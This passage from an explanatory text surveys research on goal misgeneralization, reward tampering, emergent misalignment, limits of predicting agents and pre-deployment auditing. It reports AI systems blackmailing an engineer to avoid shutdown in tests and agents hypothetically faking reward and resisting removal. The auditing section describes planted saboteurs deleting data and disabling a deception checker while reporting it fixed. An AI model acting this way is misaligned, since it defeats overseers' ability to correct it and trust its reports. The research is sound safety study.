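The most obvious remedy is to train the agent in situations where pursuing the intended goal requires different actions from pursuing other goals it might have learned. In Shah and colleagues' version of CoinRun, placing the coin at random within the last 20% of the level was enough for the agent to find it anywhere. But a designer has to know which feature to vary, and many features stay fixed throughout training without anyone noticing. Shah and colleagues imagine a scheduling assistant trained before the COVID-19 pandemic, when its user always met friends in restaurants. It might learn to book restaurants rather than to arrange whatever the user prefers.

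Another idea is to train several agents and, when they disagree, ask a person to decide what to do. This fails if the agents all learn the same wrong goal. All of Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun agents ran to the right, so comparing them would not have revealed the problem.

Armstrong and colleagues try to get around this by looking for different explanations of the reward. Their program first learns which training situations gave a reward. It then explores 50 levels with the coin in new places, without reward, and produces two candidate rewards that fit the training data. One amounts to reaching the right-hand end and the other to getting the coin. A person looks at an example of each and picks one, and the agent trains further on that one.

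| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Hand-written program that goes right | 55.5% |
| Ordinary trained agent | 59.1% |
| New method, pursuing the average of both candidates | 65.4% |
| New method, after a person chose | 71.7% |

The agent trained on the chosen reward sometimes turned back for a coin it had passed, which the ordinary agent did not do. This suggests that its goal had changed. But the agent still missed the coin in 28% of levels, so the paper's subtitle, "Solving Goal Misgeneralisation", is too optimistic. The method also needs access to the new situations before the agent acts in them. The company that owns the method ran the test and has kept the algorithm proprietary, which makes the result harder to check.

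### Will an advanced agent pursue its reward?

These experiments do not show what a far more capable agent would pursue. Three well-known arguments have different conclusions because they are based on different assumptions about what kind of agent it would be.

In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022), Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne consider an agent that plans ahead to get as much reward as possible. They imagine a box that displays how well the world is going as a number from 0 to 1. A camera reads the number and sends it to the agent as its reward. The agent has to work out what its reward depends on, and two explanations fit everything it has seen. The reward might follow the number on the box, or it might follow whatever number the camera sees.

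The agent can find out which by holding a piece of paper with a "1" on it in front of the camera. Suppose it gives the camera explanation a probability of only 10%, gets an average reward of 0.6 and expects 1,000 more steps. Trying the paper for one step costs it at most 0.6. If the paper works, the agent gains 0.4 on every later step, so the expected gain is about

$$0.1 \times 0.4 \times 1000 = 40$$

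An agent that reasons like this will try the paper. If it works, the agent has a reason to stop people from removing it. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne conclude that a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would probably interfere with the system that provides its reward, with potentially catastrophic results.

The argument assumes that the agent forms good hypotheses about the world, that experiments take few resources, and that the agent has enough freedom of action to interfere. It also assumes that the agent has no strong built-in preference for the explanation its designers had in mind. Most importantly, it assumes that the agent uses expected reward to make choices while it acts, much as KataGo uses the estimated value of a position to guide its search.

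Turner, who argued that reward is not the optimization target, rejects this last assumption for agents whose policies training adjusts directly. If an agent never covered the camera during training, reward never strengthened the tendency to do so. On this view, we should expect the agent to have a collection of tendencies that earned reward in training, and we would need a separate reason to think seeking reward is among them.

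The agent that followed the anti-expert fits Turner's account, because it received its reward as an input and kept following the anti-expert even when it saw the penalties. But it was a small agent in a simple world, and it may not have been capable of the planning that Cohen, Hutter and Osborne assume. Its failure to pursue reward is therefore weak evidence about whether an agent that understands how its reward works would pursue it.

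Hubinger and colleagues consider a network that has itself become an optimizer, meaning it searches through possible plans and rates them by an objective stored in its weights. This learned objective could be almost anything that produced good results in training, and the agent could pursue it as persistently as Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's agent pursues reward. The argument assumes that training will find a network that searches this way. Langosco and colleagues point out that goal misgeneralization does not require such a search, and that their experiments do not show one.

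| Argument | What it assumes about the agent | What the agent does if it can fake its reward |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen, Hutter and Osborne | It plans to maximize future reward | It fakes the reward |
| Turner | It acts on tendencies that training strengthened | It fakes the reward only if those tendencies lead it to |
| Hubinger and colleagues | It plans to achieve an objective that it learned | It fakes the reward only if that serves the learned objective |

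The arguments can be compatible, since one agent might learn to seek reward while another learns something else. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) treats tampering with reward as a possible form of goal misgeneralization. An agent that pursues the reward signal behaves as intended as long as doing the task is its best way to get reward. When it finds an easier way, it stops behaving as intended, which reveals its goal.

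Behavior in training cannot show which goal an agent has if the agent understands its situation well enough. Shah and colleagues describe a hypothetical agent that has an unwanted goal and knows that people will shut it down if it misbehaves, so it acts exactly like a well-behaved agent throughout training. This possibility is a good reason not to treat a clean training record as proof of a good goal, but it is not evidence that any particular agent has a bad one.

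Real incidents can be hard to interpret too, such as the attack by OpenAI agents that were apparently interested in how an evaluation was scored. An agent might do this because it pursues reward for its own sake, or because it has learned over many training tasks that knowing how the scoring works helps.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Language models show a similar gap between the behavior that training scores and the behavior it produces. Jan Betley and colleagues *fine-tuned* (further trained) existing language models on examples of code with security flaws. The models then also behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code, which researchers call *emergent misalignment*. The training scored only the code, so a model that wrote insecure code and behaved well everywhere else would have scored just as well.

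Many researchers found this surprising, and some suggested it happened because the models had taken on an evil character. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, August 2026) argued that the bad behavior is ordinary generalization. If so, it should be strongest on prompts that resemble the training data and weaken as prompts become less similar.

Li and colleagues measured similarity inside the original model, before the harmful training. As a network processes a prompt, it computes long lists of numbers called *activations*. The researchers averaged the activations for all the training prompts and measured how far the activations for each of 822 test prompts were from that average. They then trained the model on the harmful data, and another language model rated how harmful its answers were from 0 to 100.

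Across 12 combinations of model and training data, with data that included insecure code, bad medical advice and risky financial advice, the average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73. A correlation of −1 would mean that more distant prompts always got less harmful answers, and 0 would mean no relationship. The correlation for the original models was −0.07, so the pattern came from the training.

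The figure makes prediction look somewhat easier than it is. Li and colleagues calculated it from averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, which smooths out differences between individual prompts, and they reported the layer of the network with the strongest result. The pattern also appeared in many other layers.

The format of the training data also affected the misalignment rate. When the researchers rewrote advice as code and code as advice, keeping the content the same, the rate changed by about half on average. Training on advice produced much more misalignment on Betley and colleagues' questions, which also ask for opinions or advice.

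Li and colleagues also tested whether the training simply switches on a general evil character by instructing the original models to be evil. The harmfulness of these models' answers had almost no correlation with distance on average (−0.08), compared with −0.75 for the fine-tuned versions of the same four models. This counts against the evil-character explanation, but the correlation varied widely between the instructed models. It was −0.66 for one and +0.69 for another.

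The effects of small changes to a prompt were much harder to predict. The researchers took eight questions and added one or a few random word fragments to the end, which left the meaning almost the same. The harmfulness of the answers still had an average spread of 52 to 74 points on the 100-point scale, depending on the model. Distance from the training data was almost useless for predicting these differences. A more detailed measure did better, but the researchers had to fit it to answers from the harmful model itself.

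Emergent misalignment follows a pattern that can fairly be described as "ordinary generalization", but knowing the training objective is not enough to predict that pattern. Predicting it took information about the data and the original network, and predicting how a trait will spread generally takes the same kind of information.

### Good behavior that carried over

Good behavior can also carry over to new situations. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments that Anthropic ran on its own Claude models. The tests gave a model a task in a fictional company and an opportunity to do something seriously wrong, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 did so in an average of 22% of cases across three tests. The researchers then trained it further on different sets of examples, measuring the amount of text in tokens, which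 are words or parts of words.

| Additional training examples | Amount of text | Misbehavior afterward |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Claude behaves well in similar dilemmas | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Claude also explains its ethical reasons | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Claude advises a person who faces a dilemma | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

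Claude avoided the bad action in all of these examples, but examples that also gave good reasons for its actions helped far more than examples that showed only the actions. Knowing only how Claude acted in each set would therefore not have been enough to predict the set's effect. The most efficient examples were conversations in which a person faced the dilemma and Claude only gave advice, even though Claude had to act for itself in the tests.

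The quality of the advice also mattered. The researchers had Claude revise each answer to fit Anthropic's *constitution*, a document that describes how the company wants Claude to behave. Without this step, the misbehavior rate was 19%, hardly better than with no additional training.

A model could score low on the tests because it had learned only how to behave in those tests, so the researchers used a broader set of automated checks that did not resemble the training examples. Training on dilemmas similar to the tests did not reduce misbehavior on these checks, and the model trained on advice did best. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, shows the same problem. It had trained on dilemmas like those in the tests and almost never used blackmail in the tests, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on such dilemmas.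 KataGo's repairs had looked good for a similar reason when researchers replayed the old attack.

In a separate experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories about AI systems that behave admirably. The stories did not involve blackmail, but the model's blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In smaller models, the benefits of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

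This is good evidence that alignment training can affect behavior in situations very different from the training examples, but it comes from a limited set of fictional tests, mostly on small and medium-sized models from one company. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that a score of zero on their tests does not rule out harmful behavior that the tests miss.

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on different documents about how each should behave, then gave both the same alignment training. The models generalized from it to different values, so knowing everything about the final stage of training would not have been enough to predict what they would value.

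OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports less encouraging results with an OpenAI model. Training on documents about misaligned AI made the model behave worse in situations close to those in the documents, but the effect tended to disappear after the model learned to reason through problems. In more realistic conversations and tasks, it made little difference whether the documents described aligned or misaligned AI. The two companies used different models, documents and later training, so the results do not contradict each other, but they mean that success with one model is a weak basis for predicting success with another.

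By December, Anthropic's own view had become more cautious. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) says that alignment training frequently fails to carry over to new situations, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. The update also mentions that Claude and other AI systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. The May experiments still show that some training can carry over widely, but the update suggests that we can't yet assume it will. A Claude model's results in tests unlike its training are therefore better evidence of how it will behave in an unfamiliar situation than the fact that Anthropic trained it to behave well.

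## What can be proved about behavior in new situations

The CoinRun agents surprised people because they had learned the wrong goal. But even if we know an agent's goal and know that it understood its training environment, we often cannot predict what it will do in new situations. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) prove this in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*.

Bellot and colleagues make assumptions that favor the observer. The agent has a known *utility*, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how good a result is, and always makes the decision it expects to produce the most utility. It also correctly predicts the effects of every decision in the training environment, which they call being *grounded* there. The observer can't look inside the agent, but has seen enough training cases, covering every possible decision, to know all the relevant probabilities exactly.

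An *intervention* then holds some feature of the environment at a fixed value, and the agent knows about it. To choose well, the agent has to predict the intervention's effects. Bellot and colleagues represent the agent's beliefs as a *causal model*, a set of rules for how each feature depends on the others and on hidden factors. Two causal models can give the same predictions for everything that happens in training but different predictions for what happens after an intervention.

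An agent is *weakly predictable* after the intervention if the observer can prove that it won't make a particular decision. It is *strongly predictable* if the observer can prove this for every decision but one. With only two options, the two definitions are equivalent.

### One set of patients and two explanations

Bellot and colleagues illustrate the problem with a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. Its utility is 1 if the patient does well and 0 otherwise. Each patient's blood pressure is at one of two levels, 0 or 1. There are five equally common types of patient, which differ in traits such as fitness, and neither the AI nor the observer can see a patient's type.

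After training, doctors consider using the AI for patients who also take a second drug, which holds everyone's blood pressure at level 1. The table shows the results in training and what two different causal models predict for patients on the drug:

| Patient type | Blood pressure in training | A in training | B in training | A with drug, model 1 | B with drug, model 1 | A with drug, model 2 | B with drug, model 2 |
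|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

Both models fit the training results perfectly. Their predictions also match for types 1 and 4, whose blood pressure was already at level 1, so the drug changes nothing for them. The models' predictions differ for the other three types, because nobody has seen how those patients respond to either treatment at level 1.

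An AI with model 1 expects an average result of 0.2 from treatment A and 0.8 from B, so it chooses B. An AI with model 2 expects 0.8 from A and 0.4 from B, so it chooses A. The observer knows exactly what the AI wants and how it behaved in training, but can't tell which treatment it will choose.

People who naturally have a certain blood pressure may differ from people who reach it by taking a drug, and the training data contain only the natural cases. So although B worked for all the training patients whose blood pressure was at level 1 and A worked for half, B may not be the better choice for patients who reach level 1 by taking a drug.

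### When an observer can rule out a decision

The observer can still calculate limits on what the AI might believe. Types 1 and 4 make up 40% of patients, and their results are known. The other 60% could all do well or all do badly under either treatment. Treatment B works for all of the known 40%, so its average result is between 0.4 and 0.4 + 0.6 = 1. Treatment A works for only half of them, so its average is between 0.2 and 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8.

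To find the smallest advantage that B could have over A, we combine the worst case for B with the best case for A, and then do the reverse for A:

$$\min(B - A) = 0.4 - 0.8 = -0.4 \qquad\qquad \min(A - B) = 0.2 - 1 = -0.8$$

The observer can rule out a treatment only if the other has an advantage greater than zero in every model that fits the data. Both minimums are negative, so the observer can rule out neither. The observations still help a little, since without them both minimums would be −1.

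The same reasoning gives a general condition. Let $p$ be the share of training cases in which the feature already had the value that the intervention imposes, and let $a$ and $b$ be the average utilities of two decisions in those cases. Suppose that the decision doesn't affect the feature and the agent has no other information about the case. The observer can then prove that the agent won't make the decision with average $b$ if

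$$p\,a > p\,b + (1 - p), \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad a - b > \frac{1-p}{p}$$

If no alternative decision meets this condition, at least one model that fits the data makes the decision best or tied for best. Bellot and colleagues prove a version that also covers decisions that affect the feature.

| Share of training cases that already had the fixed value | Advantage needed to rule out the other decision |
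|---|---|
| 40% | more than 1.5 (impossible) |
| 50% | more than 1 (impossible) |
| 67% | more than about 0.5 |
| 80% | more than 0.25 |
| 95% | more than about 0.05 |

Utilities lie between 0 and 1, so no advantage can exceed 1. If the fixed value occurred in half of the training cases or fewer, the observer can't rule out anything, however well one decision worked. In the medical example, B's advantage at level 1 was 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so more than two-thirds of the training patients would need to be at that level. If 80% were, B would work for at least 80% of patients on the drug and A for at most 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 = 60%, so the AI would choose B whichever model it had learned.

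The condition is stricter for predictions about a particular group. Suppose the AI also sees whether a patient has some symptom. To predict its choice for patients with the symptom, the observer has to replace the $p$ in the denominator with the share of training cases that had both the symptom and blood pressure at level 1. This share is smaller, so B needs a bigger advantage. The condition is stricter because the drug might change who has the symptom.

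More training data of the same kind would not help, because the observer already knows all the probabilities. Seeing the AI trained on patients whose blood pressure someone had deliberately changed would help. Bellot and colleagues prove that when an intervention changes several features at once, training environments that fix only some of them can also narrow the limits.

The theorem is about what an observer can prove, and it allows for every model that fits the data, however contrived. Someone who had to guess the AI's choice could reasonably pick treatment B, because B did better in training, both overall and among patients at level 1. But that guess depends on an assumption about which models training tends to produce, and the assumption does not follow from the objective.

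### Relaxing the assumptions

Real observers know less than this theorem assumes. Bellot and colleagues prove that if the agent learns only that something about a feature has changed, and not how, the observer cannot rule out any decision, whatever happened in training.

Partial information about the change helps somewhat. Suppose the AI moves to a group of older patients, 90% of whom are known to have blood pressure at level 1, compared with 40% in training. B's advantage is then at least about −0.55, but for A the calculation gives a lower bound of −1, which rules nothing out.

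The agent might also be slightly wrong about its training environment. Bellot and colleagues considered models whose probabilities differ from the real ones by at most 0.1 in total. They sampled such models at random and found minimums of −0.55 for B and −0.88 for A, instead of −0.4 and −0.8.

The most important change is to let the agent have a slightly different goal. Suppose the medical AI has learned its own idea of health. It counts at least 90% of the patients who do well as healthy, but nobody knows how it counts the others. The known successes of treatment B are then worth at least 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 to the AI, while A could be worth as much as 1. B's smallest possible advantage is therefore

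$$0.9 \times 0.4 - 1 = -0.64$$

and A's is 0.9 × 0.2 − 1 = −0.82. Under this assumption alone, the minimum can never rise above zero, because the AI might count every patient on the other treatment as healthy. To rule out a treatment, the observer would also need to know how often the AI counts a bad result as a good one. A high correlation between the training objective and the agent's goal is not enough if it covers only the successes.

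### What success under many changes would reveal

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that if an agent makes good decisions under a very wide range of interventions, an observer can reconstruct a causal model of the environment from those decisions. The accuracy of the reconstruction depends on the agent's *regret*, which is how much utility it loses compared with the best possible policy. If regret is zero under every intervention in the range, the reconstruction is exact in almost all environments. If regret is small, the reconstruction is approximately right but may leave out weak causal links.

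A simplified example shows how decisions can reveal a causal model. An AI diagnoses patients and earns 1 for each correct answer. An observer wants to know $r$, the chance that a patient is ill when a drug holds blood pressure at level 1. The observer tells the AI that, with probability $q$, something has made the patient ill for certain, and that otherwise the patient is simply on the drug. The total chance of illness is

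$$q + (1 - q)\,r$$

and a good diagnostician should switch its answer from "healthy" to "ill" when this passes one half. If the AI switches at $q = 0.375$, then $r = (0.5 - 0.375)/(1 - 0.375) = 0.2$. The observer can repeat this with blood pressure held at level 0, and a different answer would show that blood pressure affects the illness. Richens and Everitt's proof uses mixtures of this kind to work backward through everything that affects the agent's utility.

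They compare such an agent to a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received an unfamiliar treatment. To make good decisions there without trial and error, the doctor must know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms.

Like the convergence theorems for self-play, this theorem has a condition that is hard to check for a real system. A good record in training doesn't show that an agent will do well under every intervention. Training may not even provide the necessary information. In the medical example, both models fit all the data. If the AI chooses B for patients on the drug, it could do worse than the best choice by as much as 0.4, and if it chooses A, by as much as 0.8. Without further information or assumptions, no training method could guarantee that the AI will choose correctly, however closely the objective matched what the doctors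 wanted.

The theorem also shows less about the agent's internals than the paper's title suggests. *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, a post on the Alignment Forum, points out that an observer can reconstruct a causal model from the agent's decisions even if no part of the agent stores or consults one. The post adds that the theorem's agent receives a direct description of each intervention, whereas real agents must detect changes through their senses.

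Richens and Everitt's proof covers only agents whose decisions don't affect the environment, such as a program that labels images. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the proof to agents whose decisions do affect the environment, such as a factory robot that moves objects.

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a related theorem about agents that pursue many goals in one environment. It shows how to recover the probabilities that govern the environment by giving the agent carefully chosen goals, without access to its weights. Suppose pressing a lever sometimes opens a door. The observer asks the agent to press it 100 times and to commit in advance to one of two results, either at most $k$ openings or more than $k$. A competent agent picks the more likely result.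 If it changes its choice when $k$ is around 70, the observer can infer that the lever works about 70% of the time.

If the true probability is $P$, the error in the recovered value is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

where $n$ is the largest number of stages in the goals the agent can handle, and $\delta$ is how far its success rate may fall short of the best possible one, as a fraction. For $P = 0.7$, $n = 101$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the error is at most about 7 percentage points. Agents that pursue only immediate results are an exception, because they can behave perfectly without their decisions revealing anything about these probabilities.

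This shows what the agent must have learned about its environment, but Richens and colleagues caution that it doesn't show how the agent uses that knowledge. Their theorem also assumes that the agent sees the full state of the environment and meets the standard on every goal in the set.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves a result that assumes only good average performance and also covers agents that see only part of their environment. If an agent does well on average at a set of prediction tasks, its memory must distinguish between most histories that call for opposite, confident predictions in those tasks. The theorem doesn't require it to distinguish between histories that the tasks never separate, so even this more general result depends on which situations the tasks include.

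### Perfect feedback and the wrong goal

These theorems about what capable agents must know take the agent's goal as given. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption and considers a training method that may return any agent that performs perfectly in training. It proves that if two goals call for the same decisions throughout training, this method may return an agent with the wrong goal.

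One example is an agent that learns to judge whether computer code is correct. A human engineer labels every training example correctly. The agent might learn to report whether code is correct, or it might learn to predict what the engineer would say. Both policies earn full reward in training. They differ on code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to notice, which is where people would most want the agent's help.

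The proof shows that the bad result is possible, not that it is likely. Real training methods favor some policies over others, and the theorem doesn't establish whether they favor the honest policy or the dishonest one here. Perfect feedback therefore doesn't guarantee an honest agent, but the theorem isn't evidence that training will produce a dishonest one.

Friedl and colleagues conclude that if the feedback contains mistakes the agent can learn to predict, every agent that maximizes reward will repeat them. For example, if the engineer always misses a certain kind of bug, the agent earns the most reward by calling code with that bug correct, so it will do this even when it could recognize the bug.

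### Testing many requirements instead of one objective

Developers could respond to this ambiguity by checking an agent against many separate requirements. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua propose a mathematical framework for this called *Aligned-PAC learning*. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", a standard theory of how many examples a learner needs before its performance on them carries over to new examples of the same kind. The standard theory uses a single objective and doesn't cover whether that objective is the right one.

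In Aligned-PAC learning, each requirement has a way of scoring mistakes, a source of test cases and a maximum average score. A self-driving car might have one requirement for copying human drivers in ordinary traffic and another for avoiding collisions in dangerous situations. Once the car meets a requirement, doing better on it gives no further credit, so driving more smoothly on an empty road can't make up for hitting obstacles.

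The requirements used in training are a sample from a larger population, and an agent that meets them may not meet the rest. To measure the difference, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua put all scores and limits on a scale from 0 to 1 and square the amount by which the agent's average score exceeds each limit. If the limit is 0.1 and the average score is 0.3, the squared violation is 0.2² = 0.04. The *misalignment gap* is the average squared violation over the whole population minus the average over the training requirements.

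Their simplest test draws $N$ fresh requirements from the population and $N$ requirements, possibly with repeats, from the training set. It then tries the agent on $k$ new examples for each. To estimate the gap to within $\varepsilon$, with a probability of at least $1 - \delta$, it is enough to take

$$N = \left\lceil \frac{8 \ln(4/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2} \right\rceil \qquad\qquad k = \left\lceil \frac{1}{\varepsilon} \right\rceil$$

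where the brackets mean rounding up. For an error of 0.1 and 95% confidence, $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 and $\delta$ is 0.05. The natural logarithm of 80 is about 4.382, so

$$N = \left\lceil \frac{8 \times 4.382}{0.01} \right\rceil = 3{,}506 \qquad\qquad k = 10$$

The test therefore needs 3,506 fresh requirements and 2 × 3,506 × 10 = 70,120 examples.

These numbers keep two sources of error small. First, the average over a random sample of 3,506 requirements can differ from the true average, but the formula limits this error to 0.025. Second, ten examples give only a rough score for each requirement. Squaring the violations turns this noise into a bias, because an unlucky score counts as a violation while a lucky one can't count as less than zero. This bias is at most 1/(4 × 10) = 0.025. Each of the two averages is therefore within 0.05 of its true value, and the difference between them is within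 0.1 of the true difference.

The error of 0.1 applies to the average squared violation, so the violations themselves can be larger than 0.1. An agent that exceeded every limit in the population by 0.3 would have an average squared violation of 0.09, so this test might not distinguish it from an agent that met every requirement. Reducing the error to 0.01 would take 350,563 fresh requirements and about 70 million examples. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also describe a more efficient test, for which reducing the error tenfold takes roughly 100 times as many examples instead of 1,000 times as many. They prove that no test can improve on that rate in general.

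Unlike a prediction based on the training objective, this result holds for any agent, however it learned, but it guarantees only an average. If the agent fails completely on one requirement in 1,000, and each failure has the largest possible squared violation, 1, these failures add only 0.001 to the average. The test would probably include three or four of them, but their effect would be within the margin of error. If the agent fails on one requirement in 100,000, there is about a 97% chance that the test will include no failures. An opponent looking for a weakness, as Wang and colleagues' adversary was, doesn't choose requirements at random.

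A stricter test accepts the agent only if it passes every requirement in the sample. With 600 requirements and 35 examples for each (21,000 in total), it has at most a 5% chance of accepting an agent that exceeds the limit by more than 0.1 on over 1% of the population of requirements. This test takes fewer examples and is easier to interpret, but it still allows the agent to fail badly on the remaining 1%. It can also reject a good agent whose true score is right at a limit.

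Both tests assume the agent was final before anyone drew the sample. If developers use the results to improve the agent, they need a new sample to test the improved version, just as testing KataGo's repairs required new attackers.

The guarantee also depends on the population from which the test cases are drawn. A test that drew KataGo's opponents from the people who played it online in 2021 would probably have missed the cyclic attack, however large the sample.

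Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave open how to choose a population of requirements that represents what people want. A long list can miss something important if many of its requirements are nearly the same, and the weight given to each requirement affects the result. They suggest that an AI could propose requirements and look for missing ones, but it might miss the same things as the agent being tested. They also have no general answer to how many training requirements an agent must meet before we can expect it to meet the others, so for now developers have to test each finished agent.

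## What examining the weights or the training data adds

Testing a finished agent does not examine its weights, which completely determine its policy. Anyone who fully understood them could predict what the agent would do in a new situation. For the poker program Cepheus, whose strategy is a table, researchers could calculate how much a perfect opponent would win. Nobody can do the same for a large neural network, so the practical question is how much a partial look at the weights or the training data improves predictions.

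### Equal scores from different computations

Two networks could learn to add whole numbers below 100 and both get every training sum right, one by storing the answers to all 10,000 possible sums and the other by learning to add the columns and carry. Given 250 + 318, the first network would have no stored answer to look up, while the second would answer 568. Someone who could see how each network computes its answers would know this in advance.

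*You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) argues that real networks have the same problem and that ordinary tests therefore can't show that a widely used AI system is safe. Most methods for making a model behave well work by changing its training data. The data shape the computations that develop inside the network, and these computations determine how it acts outside training. Developers choose the data and can watch the behavior, but they understand little about the computations that connect them.

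In the addition example, testing one larger sum would reveal the difference as well as inspection would. Inspection has a clearer advantage when nobody knows which test to run, or when the agent can recognize a test and behave differently during it.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues also argue that training can go wrong even if the objective singles out exactly the right behavior. They use *singular learning theory*, a mathematical theory of how systems such as neural networks learn, which Sumio Watanabe developed. Suppose solution $v$ does what the developers want, and solution $u$ follows a simpler rule that fits the data slightly less well. In Bayesian learning, which assigns each solution a probability based on the data, the logarithm of the odds in favor of the simple rule after $n$ examples is roughly

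$$(\lambda_v - \lambda_u)\log n - (\ell_u - \ell_v)\,n$$

Here $\ell$ is a solution's average error and $\lambda$ measures its complexity. The advantage of simplicity grows with $\log n$, but the penalty for error grows with $n$, so the more accurate solution eventually becomes more probable. If the complexities differ by 10 and the errors by 0.01, the two terms are equal when $n / \log n = 1{,}000$, at about 9,100 examples. With fewer examples, the simpler solution is more probable, even though the one with the right behavior fits the data better.

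Real training adjusts weights step by step and doesn't calculate these probabilities, so a developer can't use the formula to work out how many examples are enough. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite an experiment in which small networks approached a simpler solution that generalized before settling on a more complex one that memorized the training examples. A preference for simplicity can therefore help or hurt, depending on whether the intended behavior is the simple one.

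### Looking inside KataGo

Wang and colleagues examined KataGo's activations to find out why it misjudges the rings of stones in the cyclic attack. The network they studied has about 40 layers, and each layer computes 256 *channels*. Each channel is a grid with one number for every point on the board. A single position therefore produces more than 10,000 channels and nearly four million numbers, too many to read without knowing what to look for.

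The researchers knew what to look for. They took positions with a closed ring and opened it by recoloring one or two stones or moving one stone by one space. The same groups were still safe or doomed, the best move stayed the same, and the score changed by at most a point. Because almost nothing else had changed, a large difference in the activations was probably due to the ring.

At layer 26, two or three channels differed across the whole board, and no earlier layer showed anything comparable. The same channels stood out in a position the researchers built by hand, one from a game between KataGo and a person, and one based on a game against the adversary. When the researchers changed a stone in a position where the ring was already open, the channels showed nothing unusual, so they don't react to every small change.

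The researchers also compared nine networks from KataGo's training history, including two that had trained on cyclic positions. On a position with a closed ring, the more recent of the two differed from the unrepaired network in the same channels at layer 26, but noticeable differences between them had already begun around layers 16 to 22. Wang and colleagues therefore suggest that the channels may show the effects of the mistake rather than its root cause.

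The channels also stood out, though less strongly, when the ring was in no danger. An alarm built from them would have to distinguish rings about to die from safe ones, a distinction KataGo gets wrong.

An opponent trained through play had already found the weakness before this analysis. Without those games, nobody would have had a reason to compare closed rings with open ones. Wu's experiments with edited positions also traced the error to closed rings, without using activations. Examining the network's internals added a likely place to study or repair the error. Knowing the channels for closed rings would not have helped anyone find the later gift attack, which depends on a rule about repeated positions.

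### Knowing everything a Go program knows

Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher, proposed the much more ambitious goal of knowing everything that the best available Go program knows about Go. The program must be the best, or not measurably worse than the best, at the time the goal is met, so researchers' understanding has to keep up as Go programs improve.

A person who met the challenge could predict, without testing it, how the program would respond to *mimic Go*, in which the opponent copies its moves on the opposite side of the board, or to strategies that nobody has used before. The person could also write a new program that plays just like the original without copying its weights. With that much knowledge of KataGo, someone could have found the cyclic attack without playing a game.

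Meeting the challenge would also let a person play as well as the program, which is one reason to doubt that anyone can. Some of what a network knows may have no short explanation. It might judge a position by adding up 20,000 features of the board, each multiplied by a different number, and the only justification for those numbers might be that they predict the winner well. Chess endgame tables raise a similar difficulty. They list the correct result for every position with only a few pieces left, and it isn't clear what there is to understand about them beyond how a computer produced the list. Skeptics also point out that nobody has defined what it means for a Go program to "know" something.

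An easier version would only require a system that truthfully answers any question about what the program knows, so no person would have to hold all the knowledge at once. But someone would still have to ask the right question. A user who had never thought about rings could ask KataGo's interpreter many sensible questions without learning of the weakness.

### Auditing models with planted behavior

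Researchers can test an audit by planting bad behavior in a model and seeing whether the auditors find it. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's pre-release checks this way in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. They fine-tuned three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data or damaging code. Two other models had no such training. All five came from a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with knowledge of the company's internal systems.

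An automated agent ran about 2,100 test conversations with the models, scored the conversations and wrote summaries. A human researcher then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs. The researcher got all five right, giving each saboteur a probability above 97% and each of the others less than 50%. Flipping a coin for each model would have a 1 in 32 chance of getting all five right.

In one conversation, the model's task was to fix a crashing program that checks AI outputs for signs of deception. It changed the functions that load the warning signs so that they returned empty lists, then reported that the program was working again.

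Working alone, the automated agent identified only one of the three saboteurs. It had recorded clear evidence against the other two and had usually flagged the individual conversations correctly, but it left that evidence out of its overall summaries. The average scores didn't help, because even the two models without sabotage training misbehaved in various ways more often than Anthropic's released models. The human found the evidence by reading the conversations with the worst scores.

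The audit succeeded without anyone examining weights. The auditors looked at what the models did and at the reasoning they wrote out, which in one case mentioned a hidden goal of sabotaging Anthropic. The test was easy, though, because the sabotaging models had not been trained to hide their behavior from auditors. Treutlein and colleagues acknowledge that a model that sabotaged more subtly, or behaved well whenever it recognized an audit, would be harder to catch. Some of the training data would have revealed more than any conversation. For instance, one of the models was trained on examples in which a model deletes test files while claiming to tidy up the code.

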